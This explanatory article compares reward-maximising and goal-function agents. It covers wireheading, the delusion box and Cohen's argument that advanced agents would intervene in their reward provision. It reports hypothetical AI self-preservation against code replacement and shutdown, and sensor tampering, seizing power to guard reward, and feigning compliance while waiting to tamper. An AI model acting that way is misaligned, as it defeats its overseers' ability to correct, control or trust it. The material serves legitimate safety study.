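# Reward signals and goal functions: what changes when an agent maximises a goal over world states

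## Reward signals, goal functions and two ways of choosing an action

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners are both agents. Designers must give an agent something to aim at, and there are two basic ways to do it. They can send the agent a reward, a number that rises when the work goes well, and build it to pick the actions it expects to bring the most reward. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from trial and feedback. Or they can give the agent a function of its own that scores states of the world, and build it to pick the actions that lead to high-scoring states.

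While an agent is weak, it behaves much the same whether it maximises a reward signal or a goal function over world states. The behaviour differs once the agent can act on the equipment that produces or carries the reward. A reward maximiser then has a reason to tamper with that equipment, because it can get a high reward without doing the task. An agent with a goal over world states seems to have no such reason. Researchers have studied how far this holds, and what disadvantages the second design has, since the early 2010s.

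### Signal, rule and function

The world state is the whole condition of the world at a given moment. In a chess game, it includes the positions of the pieces and the wiring of the machine that reads the board. The agent can rarely observe all of this. It builds a world model from observations, such as camera images. A world model is a learned account of the hidden state and of how actions change it.

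The reward signal is the number the agent receives at each step. It is a physical event, such as a voltage on a wire or a value in a memory cell. The reward function is the rule that produces the signal, usually a computer program or a person's judgement. Writers often say "reward" for both, which does little harm until the signal differs from what the function would produce. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes the reward function the designers implemented from the one they intended. Its running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The implemented rule gives one point for each diamond in a goal area and deducts one for each rock there.

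Several things can go wrong even in a world this small. In misspecification, the designers write a rule that differs from what they meant, for example by forgetting the deduction for rocks. In function tampering, the agent alters the program so that rocks count as diamonds. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program alone but paints the rocks so that the program's camera registers diamonds.

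A goal function, which most of the papers call a utility function, also takes a state and returns a score, and its scores may be the same as the reward function's. But a reward function runs outside the agent and scores the state that has occurred, and the agent receives the score over a channel. The agent evaluates a goal function itself, before it acts, on the states that its world model predicts.

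### The two decision rules

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set the two designs side by side in the simplest case, where the agent takes one action and receives one reward. Their reward maximiser takes the action a with the largest value of

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r, summed over all states s and all rewards r.

Their goal-function agent takes the action with the largest value of

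V(a) = Σ B(s|a) · u(s), summed over all states s.

Here s is a world state that might result from the action, and r is a reward that might arrive. B stands for the agent's beliefs, so the probabilities are its own estimates and may be wrong. B(s|a) is the probability it gives to ending up in state s if it takes action a, and B(r|s) is the probability it gives to receiving reward r if the state is s. The goal function u assigns each state a number, u(s). In both rules the agent multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results (Σ means a sum). It does this for every available action and takes the one with the highest total. Both agents use the same B(s|a) to predict the results of their actions, but the second rule does not contain r. This is why Everitt and Hutter find it easy to believe that the goal-function agent will leave its reward sensor alone.

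Their example is an agent that plays chess and receives, through a sensor, a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose that honest play wins with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4, and that each result brings its reward with probability 1. The reward maximiser then values honest play at 0.6 × 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 × (−1) = 0.2. If the other agent has a goal function that scores won boards 1 and lost boards −1, it also values honest play at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. An observer could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

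Each agent could also neglect the game, lose it, and rewire the sensor so that it always reports 1. Both predict with probability 1 that this will result in a lost board and a rigged sensor. A reward of 1 is certain in that state, so the reward maximiser values the action at 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, five times the value of honest play. The goal-function agent values it at −1, the lowest possible score. The agents agree on the facts, but the reward maximiser's calculation includes no penalty for losing the game or breaking the sensor.

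The problem grows with the agent's ability. Suppose the rewiring works with probability q, and the sensor reports the loss if the attempt fails. The action is then worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, to the reward maximiser. This exceeds 0.2 when q exceeds 0.6, so the agent chooses rigging once it is more likely to succeed at rigging than at chess. For the goal-function agent, the action is worth −1 whatever q is.

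This result does not hold for every goal function, because the world state includes the sensor and a goal function can refer to it. Everitt and Hutter construct a goal function whose score is whatever the sensor would report, and an agent with that function rigs the sensor just as a reward maximiser does. Their proof that a goal-function agent has no incentive to delude itself covers only functions that ignore the sensor and depend on the rest of the state. Even then, the agent is not averse to rigging the sensor. If it could do so without affecting its play, it would value an honest game at 0.2 whether or not it rigged the sensor.

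Reward has a large practical advantage, however. A person can steer a reward maximiser by giving reward in proportion to their satisfaction, without specifying what a satisfactory state is. For a goal-function agent, someone has to write u in terms of the agent's internal representation of states, which its designers may be unable to read if it is a neural network. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, the goal-function agent is protected against a rigged signal, unlike a reinforcement learner, but is harder to control.

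### Wireheading

Rigging the sensor is a case of wireheading, which means getting a high reward or score by interfering with how it is produced or reported instead of doing the task. The word comes from science fiction, but the phenomenon was discovered in a laboratory at McGill University, where Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, found that a weak current in certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. The discovery was partly luck. According to James Olds's own account, reprinted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, an electrode missed its target and landed in another nerve pathway. The rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received the current.

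Olds then starved the animal for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. It received the current halfway down the right arm, stopped there, and never reached the food. Later rats could stimulate themselves by stepping on a pedal, and *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour at some brain sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. To reach the pedal, well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave their feet far more painful shocks than rats that had gone a day without eating would bear for food.

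Everitt and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. Olds's record-holder did sleep, and rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down markedly when the sessions ran through the day and night. The starvation finding comes from other studies, mentioned in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, in which rats with a choice between food and self-stimulation chose the current even when they starved. That paper's own rats lost some weight under up to six weeks of constant stimulation and then regained it. Because the current ran continuously, they never had to give up food to get it, so their recovery is only weak evidence of what a rat will choose.

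Olds took the pressing as a sign of pleasure. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* recounts that later research attributed it to "wanting", which can occur without "liking". This distinction hardly matters for the comparison with machines, because r in the first decision rule is only a number that drives choice. Like the chess agent, the rats used a shortcut, since the electrode set off the brain's reward system without the food that normally does so. But the experimenters had built the shortcut, and the rat found it by accident and learned from the result, whereas the reward maximiser in the formula computes in advance that a rigged sensor would increase its reward.

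*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, the wider term for exploiting flaws in a reward function. In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but captures the designers' purpose badly, whereas in wireheading the agent interferes with the measurement. A better reward function helps with ordinary reward hacking, but preventing wireheading requires that the agent have no control over its reward signal, however good the reward function is.

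### The experience machine

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference between their two agents with a thought experiment from Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagined a device that could give anyone any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the body floated in a tank with electrodes attached. The person inside would believe it was all real. Everitt and Hutter write that a reward maximiser would enter the machine and a goal-function agent would not. Nozick held that people would not plug in for life, because we want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody manufactured. In a 1989 version, he described a man whose happiness rests on the pretended love and admiration of the people around him. The man wants to take pleasure in these things, but he also "wants them to be so."

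The parallel with Nozick's experience machine is good but inexact. People who enter the machine forget that they have done so, but the reward maximiser needs no illusion, since it can correctly represent the chess game as lost and still collect its reward. The goal-function agent stays out of the machine only if its function scores something beyond the agent's own experience. If the function scored only how pleasant that experience was, the agent would enter.

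Nozick was arguing about what is good for human beings, and the evidence on that question has become less clear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of people declined to plug in in one survey and 71% in another. It adds that about a third of those who declined in the first survey had disregarded the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. These findings do not affect the two agents' answers, which are determined by their decision rules.

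### AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser

The general theory of reward maximising extends beyond one move and one reward, and centres on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. AIXI treats every computable environment, together with its reward function, as a hypothesis about the world. It initially gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight, adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and plans for the highest expected sum of rewards over time. No other agent can expect more reward on average across all those environments with those weights. No computer can run AIXI, and the known approximations are still impractical, so it serves only as an upper limit. Standard AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts on.

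AIXI tries to maximise the reward it receives. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend it to agents with other utility functions, partly because a goal that users can specify may be safer than an external signal. Their functions score histories, which are sequences of the agent's actions and perceptions. This is more general than adding up rewards, but it is not a goal function over world states, because a history of the chess game with a rigged sensor contains the sensor's report and not the board. They also cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Taken literally, this hypothesis implies that the agent with the rigged sensor has reached its goal.

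### Two senses of internalising

The phrase "the agent internalises its reward structure" naturally describes the step from a reward signal to a goal function, but it covers two different events. In one, a designer writes the scoring rule into the agent's decision procedure, replacing r with u(s). The agent then has that goal by construction, as in the chess example.

In the other, the action comes from a neural network whose weights were set by reinforcement learning. Engineers adjust the weights so that actions which brought high reward become more likely and others less likely. Reward is used only after an action has been chosen, to change the weights, and the trained network need not predict r or aim at it. This is the central point of the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that it is a mistake to treat reward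 as the trained agent's goal function. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes two possible results of training. The network's own objective may change until it matches the one the trainers reward, and the paper uses "internalization" only for this case. Alternatively, the network may only model the trainers' objective, as it would any other fact about its surroundings, and pursue something else.

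Trained agents can wirehead without being good reward maximisers. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), small agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, could relieve their simulated needs by refilling the signal themselves. In both tasks tested, they did this and left the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal in every setting checked. An agent that followed the first decision rule with accurate beliefs would have solved the task. A modest penalty for refilling was enough to make the trained agents return to the task.

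### Where the views part

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these distinctions. Some hold that a capable reward maximiser will take over its signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents tampering as the only rational course for an agent intent on maximising reward, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations, models the idea formally. Others argue that a goal function over a world model removes the incentive to tamper. Their critics reply that the agent would still have reason to tamper with the inputs and beliefs from which it infers the state of the world. Advocates of value learning keep the reward but treat it as evidence about a goal the agent is uncertain of. Those who reason from trained networks doubt that either decision rule describes what training produces. Much of the disagreement concerns four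 questions: whether an agent will keep its goal function and let people correct it; whether anyone can state a goal in terms of a world model the agent has yet to learn; how much harm an error in the function causes once a capable agent maximises it; and what today's trained models in fact pursue.

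## The view that a reward maximiser will take over its reward signal

The case against maximising an external reward holds even when the reward function is well written. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that any rule for producing reward has to run on physical equipment, and some sequences of actions alter or replace that equipment. So nobody can implement an abstract objective perfectly. Everitt and colleagues ask whether sufficiently capable reinforcement learners will always find ways to get reward by altering the equipment. The answer affects how far engineers can scale up reinforcement learning and whether safe general AI needs a different design.

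Anyone who holds this view has to show that a reward maximiser would prefer to take over its reward signal if it knew of a way, and that a capable agent would come to know of one. They also have to show that the result would be dangerous, since an agent that only collects reward might be useless but harmless.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers the question of preference using an agent closely related to AIXI. At each step, the agent receives an observation made up of a reward between 0 and 1 and other information about the world. It chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of future steps.

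They place a device called the delusion box between the agent and the world, and every observation passes through it. Part of each action is a small program that the box applies to the next observation before passing it to the agent. The rest of the action goes to the world as usual. Initially, the program leaves observations unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut that lets an agent alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

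The best program for a reward maximiser is obvious: replace every reward with 1. But the agent learns about its surroundings from experience and cannot be sure that the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to having a delusion box, and r the reward it expects per step if it has one and does not use it. An attempt to use the box brings a reward of 1 if the box exists, and at worst 0 if it does not. Hence

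value of using the box ≥ P(DB) × 1.

If the agent leaves the box alone, it expects r in a world that has one. For a world without one, Ring and Orseau make the assumption most favourable to honesty, which is that honest behaviour earns the maximum of 1:

value of not using the box ≤ P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r).

The agent must prefer the box once the lowest possible value of using it exceeds the highest possible value of not using it, that is, once P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r). Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1, and so

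P(DB) > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If the agent is 80% sure the box exists, using it is worth at least 0.8 and abstaining at most 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, so the agent uses it. At 50%, using the box is worth at least 0.5 and abstaining at most 0.8. The agent might still use it, because the threshold is only an upper limit on the confidence it needs to switch. If it expected 0.6 from honest behaviour whether or not the box existed, and nothing from a failed attempt, it would switch to using the box at 60% confidence.

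Designers can postpone the switch by raising the reward for honest work. An r of 0.9 raises the threshold to about 0.91. But the threshold stays below 1 as long as honest work brings less than the full reward, so an agent that grows confident enough will cross it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Ring and Orseau add that this design would not prevent the switch.

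*AIXIjs* (2017) describes a program for demonstrating agents of this family, which includes a playable version of this scenario. In its grid world, one tile lets the agent rewrite its sensors so that every reward becomes about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules. This illustrates the agent's preference for taking over its reward signal well, but because the designers put the tile there, it doesn't show how often real environments offer such a shortcut or how readily an agent would find one.

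### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In this first model, an agent risks nothing by using the delusion box, because the environment cannot alter the agent. Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to read and rewrite the agent's program. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

In one special case, the agent's program can take only two forms: the original reward maximiser, or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The original agent knows its environment fully. It needs to overwrite only the reward, so it still receives accurate information about the world. It sets the box to report 1 while its code is intact, and it receives 0 if the environment turns it into the simpleton. Its reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1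 if the original code has survived and 0 otherwise. Because the reward maximiser and the survival agent also look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

Suppose such an agent looks ten steps ahead and predicts that its operators will replace its code after three. It expects a total reward of 3 if it lets them and 10 if it can stop them, whether or not the original task gets done.

Ring and Orseau conclude more than this case proves. They infer that real reward maximisers with access to a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and they expect learning agents to approach the same behaviour in the limit. They present their results as statements with supporting arguments, and give proofs only where they can. But they also argue that in some environments a survival agent that is still learning stops exploring. Once it gives enough weight to the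 hypothesis that an action will get its code deleted, it never tries that action again, even if the danger has passed. Such an agent could miss information that would help it survive, although it would still have a reason to resist replacement.

### Human goals as a means to reward

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) turned the problem into a general argument about design. Dewey argues that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. This is not a human goal, so the actions of very capable agents of this kind will often conflict with what people want. Designers can reward such an agent for doing things that people value, but it will do them only as a means, and only while it can find no better way to get reward.

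*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward maximiser to a hungry dog. A hungry dog is easier to train with food, as long as it thinks obeying the trainer is the best way to get some. If the trainer cannot see the dog, or if there is spilled food nearby, a hungry dog is less helpful than a well-fed one.

Dewey argues that a reward maximiser becomes harder to direct as it becomes more capable. A weak agent has few ways to get reward other than the one its designers intended. A more capable agent finds more of them and succeeds at them more often, so obedience is the best option in fewer situations. A penalty for tampering can deter attempts that are likely to fail, but it reaches the agent through the same channel as the reward, so an agent that tampers successfully controls the penalty too.

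Putting a person in charge of the reward does not solve the problem, because the person then becomes part of the reward mechanism. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that the agent would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Two years after Dewey's paper, Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* surveyed the literature and proposed several protections, but concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving agents above a certain level of ability.

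### The message and what it refers to

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P(DB) to rise as high as their argument requires. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason to expect this of a capable agent. They consider any agent that learns about its goal from its observations. A large reward is a message that something in the world satisfied the people who sent it, and the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

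Michael Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using a thought experiment that sets aside the usual difficulty of defining a good outcome. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. After a while, two models can explain the agent's past rewards. Reward equals the number on the box in the distal model and the number in the camera's image in the proximal model. Both models fit the past rewards perfectly because the two numbers have always been the same.

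The agent can test the two models with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent writes 1 on the paper and holds it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward comes through the camera. This refutes the distal model, which the agent's designers hoped it would learn. According to the proximal model, the agent can get more reward by controlling what the camera sees. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a version in which the agent receives reward when its camera detects a smile, and glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

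An interviewer suggests that the designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent not to count the result. Cohen replies that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a revised proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. This model fits the new data as well as the distal model does, but it is slightly more complicated. Cohen would like to see research on whether designers could complicate the proximal model so much that the agent never considers it.

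### The six assumptions

Cohen and his co-authors do not claim that every reward maximiser would behave this way. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen lists six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it tests its hypotheses when a test is cheap and the answer is useful.
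3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. The experiment that would separate the two models costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would let it take over the world, and so keep control of its reward.
6. It is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

If the assumptions about hypotheses, planning, bias and cost hold, the agent tries the experiment and learns that it can control its reward by controlling the camera. If the assumptions about its options and its opponents also hold, the result is catastrophe, because people would try to stop the agent and would lose.

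Critics have disputed the idea that an agent would investigate its reward in order to get more of it. Cohen defends the idea with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to find out what earns points. *Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether training produces agents that would choose reward over completing the task if they could have only one. A note added in 2023 limits that essay to model-free methods such as PPO, so it does not directly address an agent that uses a world model to plan for reward. Cohen answers that an agent that has to discover what counts as success while it works must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with those observations, whether or not anyone calls them reward.

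The assumption about bias seems the least secure, because learning systems will differ in how they weigh rival hypotheses. Cohen grants that it fails for a chess program. The hypothesis that winning brings reward is far simpler than one that includes planet Earth and a computer simulating the game, so a rational program would spend no time on the complicated one. But an agent that does economically useful work in the physical world already has to model cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little to what it must represent.

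Designers can also break some of the assumptions on purpose. Cohen says that he has designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, although he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. He discusses three safer designs:

- **A myopic agent** maximises only its next few rewards. An experiment would use up a large part of the time it cares about, so the assumption of low cost fails. The designers must still consider whether the agent could break the clock that ends its working period, which might take much less time than taking over the world.
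- **An isolated agent** shares a sealed room with its operator, to whom it can only display text. It counts only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. If the engineers get the seal right, no available action leads to a takeover. The agent might still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers.
- **A pessimistic agent** judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts. If it considers enough models, one of them will predict low reward from any drastic new step, so it avoids such steps.

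Cohen expects that other AI systems would not keep a dangerous agent in check if they were reward maximisers too, because the agent could offer them maximum reward forever in return for standing aside. He also considers two equally able agents, one of which earns reward by thwarting the other, and thinks the balance would collapse as soon as either gained an advantage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests making the reward function itself an agent, which would look for situations that the main system rates highly but a person does not. The checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the agent it checks.

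### Whether a wireheaded agent would be harmless

Some people accept that a capable AI would seize its reward signal and find this reassuring. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wrote in a tongue-in-cheek tweet, reproduced in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, that a superintelligent AI will never take on anything "harder than hacking its reward function". The essay *The Lebowski Theorem* sets out the reasoning. An AI that scores points for smiles could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but feeding its own cameras pictures of smiles, or raising the counter directly, would be faster and less risky. The same goes for any other catastrophe. Once the AI had its maximum score, it would have no reason to do anything else.

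This view is plausible for simple systems. Tomasik (2014) gives the example of a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever. He expects simple reinforcement learners that wirehead by accident to get stuck and accomplish little of importance. The small PPO-trained agents that refilled their own signals and neglected their tasks also fit this description.

Dewey's reply concerns agents that plan, which maximise the reward they expect over the whole period they look ahead. Seizing reward today does not guarantee such an agent reward next year. Future reward requires power, working equipment and the absence of anyone who might take back control, so the agent has reason to secure resources and guard its reward after it controls the signal. It would also be well able to do so. Ring and Orseau compare their agent to a human drug user, but point out that the agent can still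 reason and receive information from the world.

The argument from ease fails because a reward maximiser ranks tasks by expected reward, with no penalty for effort, rather than by difficulty as Bach's rule does. Suppose an agent looks 10,000 days ahead and can receive at most 1 unit of reward a day. Honest work earns it 0.6 a day, or 6,000 in all. If it rigs its sensor today, it gets 1 a day until its operators notice and switch it off, say after three days, for a total of 3. It could instead work honestly for 100 days while it prepares to seize the sensor and prevent anyone from taking it back. If this plan succeeds with probability p, and failure brings no further reward, the agent expects 60 + 9,900 × p, which is more than 6,000 whenever p exceeds 0.6. The easy hack yields the least reward of the three plans. A reader's comment under *The Lebowski Theorem* similarly argues that an AI that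 directly hacks its reward will be turned off within days, whereas one that builds a second AI to protect its reward could receive the maximum until the sun burns out.

The agent also has no obvious point at which to stop. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen imagines an agent that is almost certain of maximum reward for the next million years, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing it. If some further action would reduce that chance to one in ten million, the agent takes it. The University of Oxford announcement mentions defences against a comet that might strike the agent's sensors. The agent can always use more energy for such defences, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

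Cohen argues that the agent would not choose the seemingly easier option of tampering with its own memory so that it no longer registers low rewards, because no model consistent with its experience would predict more reward from doing this. The agent could also set the memory cell that stores its reward to the maximum and try to keep it there, but someone could reset the cell or shut down the computer the next day, so the agent would also have to guard the computer.

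Dewey's reply is weaker against an agent with a short horizon. An agent that counted only the next three days of reward would lose nothing by rigging its sensor at once and letting its operators switch it off afterwards. Cohen doubts that a far-sighted agent would try small-scale tampering, because anything that looked bad would get it shut down and it would lose all its later reward. If he is right, such an agent would work without tampering for as long as its operators could stop it, and they could not tell from its behaviour that it was waiting for a chance to tamper.

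## The view that a goal function over a world model removes the incentive

Sealed rooms and short horizons restrict a reward maximiser, but it still aims at reward. Dewey in 2011 and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard in 2012 each proposed giving the agent a different aim. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) offers his design as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. His agent learns a model of its environment, and its goal function scores the states of that model.

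Hibbard took the idea from introspection. While writing, he could not see his dogs, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he could not hear them, resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judged from his mental model of them, built from observations, that they were reasonably happy. He would therefore avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were. A film also gives him false observations, but he uses them to update his model of a make-believe world, which plays a different part in his motives.

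Replacing the reward with a goal does not by itself remove the incentive. Ring and Orseau also considered a goal-seeking agent, which has no reward signal and scores 1 when it reaches its goal. They concluded that it would use the delusion box too, because they defined its goal as a condition on its observations and the box can produce any observation. For example, if the goal is a camera image of a won chess game, a photograph of a won board satisfies it as well as a victory does.

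In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard explains that his agent behaves differently because deluding oneself is an action, and his function takes the agent's actions as well as its observations. An agent whose function takes only observations cannot take account of having blinded itself. Hibbard's function can give a low score to a history in which the agent put up the photograph and a high score to one in which it won the game, even though the camera shows the same image in both.

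### Hibbard's two steps

In the first step, the agent infers a model. Let h be the history of everything it has done and observed. The agent looks for the program q that best explains h, which is the one with the largest value of

P(h|q) × ρ(q).

The programs can make random choices. P(h|q) is the probability that q would produce the agent's observations in response to its actions. ρ(q) is the probability the agent gave to q before it observed anything, which halves with each extra bit of program length.

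Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. For a program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, Hibbard calculates P(h|q) as 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A second program that produces 1 and 0 with equal probability gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the second program is one bit shorter, its prior probability is twice as high, so the agent prefers it. But if the observations continue in the same proportions, the agent will prefer the first program after 90 observations, because the advantage of its slightly better fit compounds.

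In the second step, the agent computes a score from the model. The model has internal states that the agent cannot observe. Let z be one possible history of those states. The goal function u_q gives a score to h and z together, and the agent weights each score by the probability of z:

u(h) = Σ P(z|h,q) × u_q(h,z), summed over all z.

For example, suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly guessing whether a hidden switch is on and 0 for a wrong guess, and its model gives a probability of 0.9 that the switch is on. A guess of "on" has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. To choose an action, the agent predicts the histories that might follow each one, scores them this way, and takes the action with the highest expected total, giving less weight to later scores.

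The designers have to write the goal function before the agent has learned its model, so they describe what they care about and rely on an algorithm to match the description to something in the model. The agent first follows a training function that makes it explore, then switches to the goal function at a chosen time.

In 2012 Hibbard knew of no algorithm that was sure to find the best program. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* he proves that one exists for any finite history. A program that lists the agent's observations reproduces them with certainty, and a longer program has too low a prior probability to beat it. The agent therefore has to check only programs up to the length of that one. There are still far too many of these to check in practice, so a real agent would have to approximate.

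An online post, *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, makes a similar change to AIXI. It keeps every program that fits the history, weighted by length, and replaces the sum of rewards with a function of the program and the agent's actions. According to the post, this removes any danger of wireheading. The post says the function only has to compute everything that happens in the program and decide how desirable it is, but that is a demanding task.

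### A world of three hidden variables

Hibbard's first example is a world with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either 1 or 0. At every step, they change by these rules:

- With probability 0.99, s becomes 1 if exactly one of r and v was 1 at the previous step, and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

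As long as the 1% reversals do not occur, the world repeats a cycle of seven states:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining combination, in which all three variables are 0, repeats itself until a reversal ends it.

The agent has two sensors, o, which shows s, and p, which shows v. Neither shows r. At each step the agent sets four action variables, a, b, c and d. Variable a is its guess at r, and b is a switch. The sensors work normally when b is 0, but when b is 1, o shows c and p shows d, so the switch is a simple delusion box. The goal function gives 1 when a equals r and 0 otherwise. None of the agent's actions affects s, r or v.

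The agent has to discover these rules from its sensors, and Hibbard argues that it very likely will if its training is long enough. Two variables have only four combinations, so they cannot account for a cycle of seven. If the agent overrides its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the readings usually resume at the point the cycle would have reached, so there must be variables behind the sensors that track the position in the cycle. Hibbard also wrote a program that tried all 1,458 combinations of the shortest possible rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He does not claim a proof. The random reversals might coincide with something the agent did, and the agent could then learn a connection that does not exist.

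### Why the agent leaves the box alone

An agent that leaves its sensors working can guess r correctly at every step, because o always shows the value that r will take next. At step 4 of the cycle, for example, o is 1, so the agent knows that s is 1. Since r copies the previous value of s, r must be 1 at step 5, and the agent scores a point by guessing 1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives this agent's accuracy as 0.99, but under the rules in the book it can be perfect. The argument works with either figure.

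Suppose the agent overrides its sensors for a single step. It does not see s at that step and has to calculate it from earlier values. The calculation is right with probability 0.99, so the agent's expected score at the next step falls from 1 to 0.99. Nothing offsets this loss, because the goal function does not refer to the sensor readings.

If the agent keeps the override on, it misses more and more reversals. Its best guess is right about 72% of the time after 70 steps without observing the world, and about 51% of the time after 350. Its accuracy eventually falls to chance, so its score approaches 0.5 a step, compared with 1 for an agent that keeps watching. The agent can predict this because its model includes the effect of the switch, so it leaves b at 0, as Hibbard states in Proposition 3.

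As in the chess example, the result depends on the goal function not taking the sensor reading as an input. If the function gave 1 whenever o showed 1, the same agent would average only 0.5 with its sensors working, because s is 1 half the time in the long run. It could score 1 at every step by setting b and c to 1, so it would use the box constantly.

In Hibbard's second example, the goal refers to a variable that the sensor does show. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent scores by predicting the value one step ahead. It could easily make its sensor agree with every prediction, but this would not make the predictions true. Hibbard calculates that the agent scores 0.875 a step in the long run with a working sensor and 0.5 without one, so this agent leaves the box alone too.

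### Dewey's observation-utility maximiser

Dewey's agent, which he calls an observation-utility maximiser, has a function U that scores whole histories of actions and observations, and it chooses the action with the highest expected U. *Robust Delegation* (2018), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares it with a reward maximiser by imagining a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants a high output from the box has a reason to hack it. But the agent could instead run the expected outcome of each plan through the box and choose the plan that the box rates highest. The box would then give a low rating to the plan to hack it. According to the essay, a reinforcement learner keeps working against every attempt to stop it from wireheading, whereas with Dewey's agent "the problem vanishes."

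The sensors are a harder case, because U depends on a history that contains only the agent's actions and observations. Dewey answers that a properly designed U accounts for how reliable the sensors are. If the agent tampers with a sensor, the history will contain evidence of the tampering, and U will discount what that sensor reports. Tampering therefore does not produce histories with a high expected utility.

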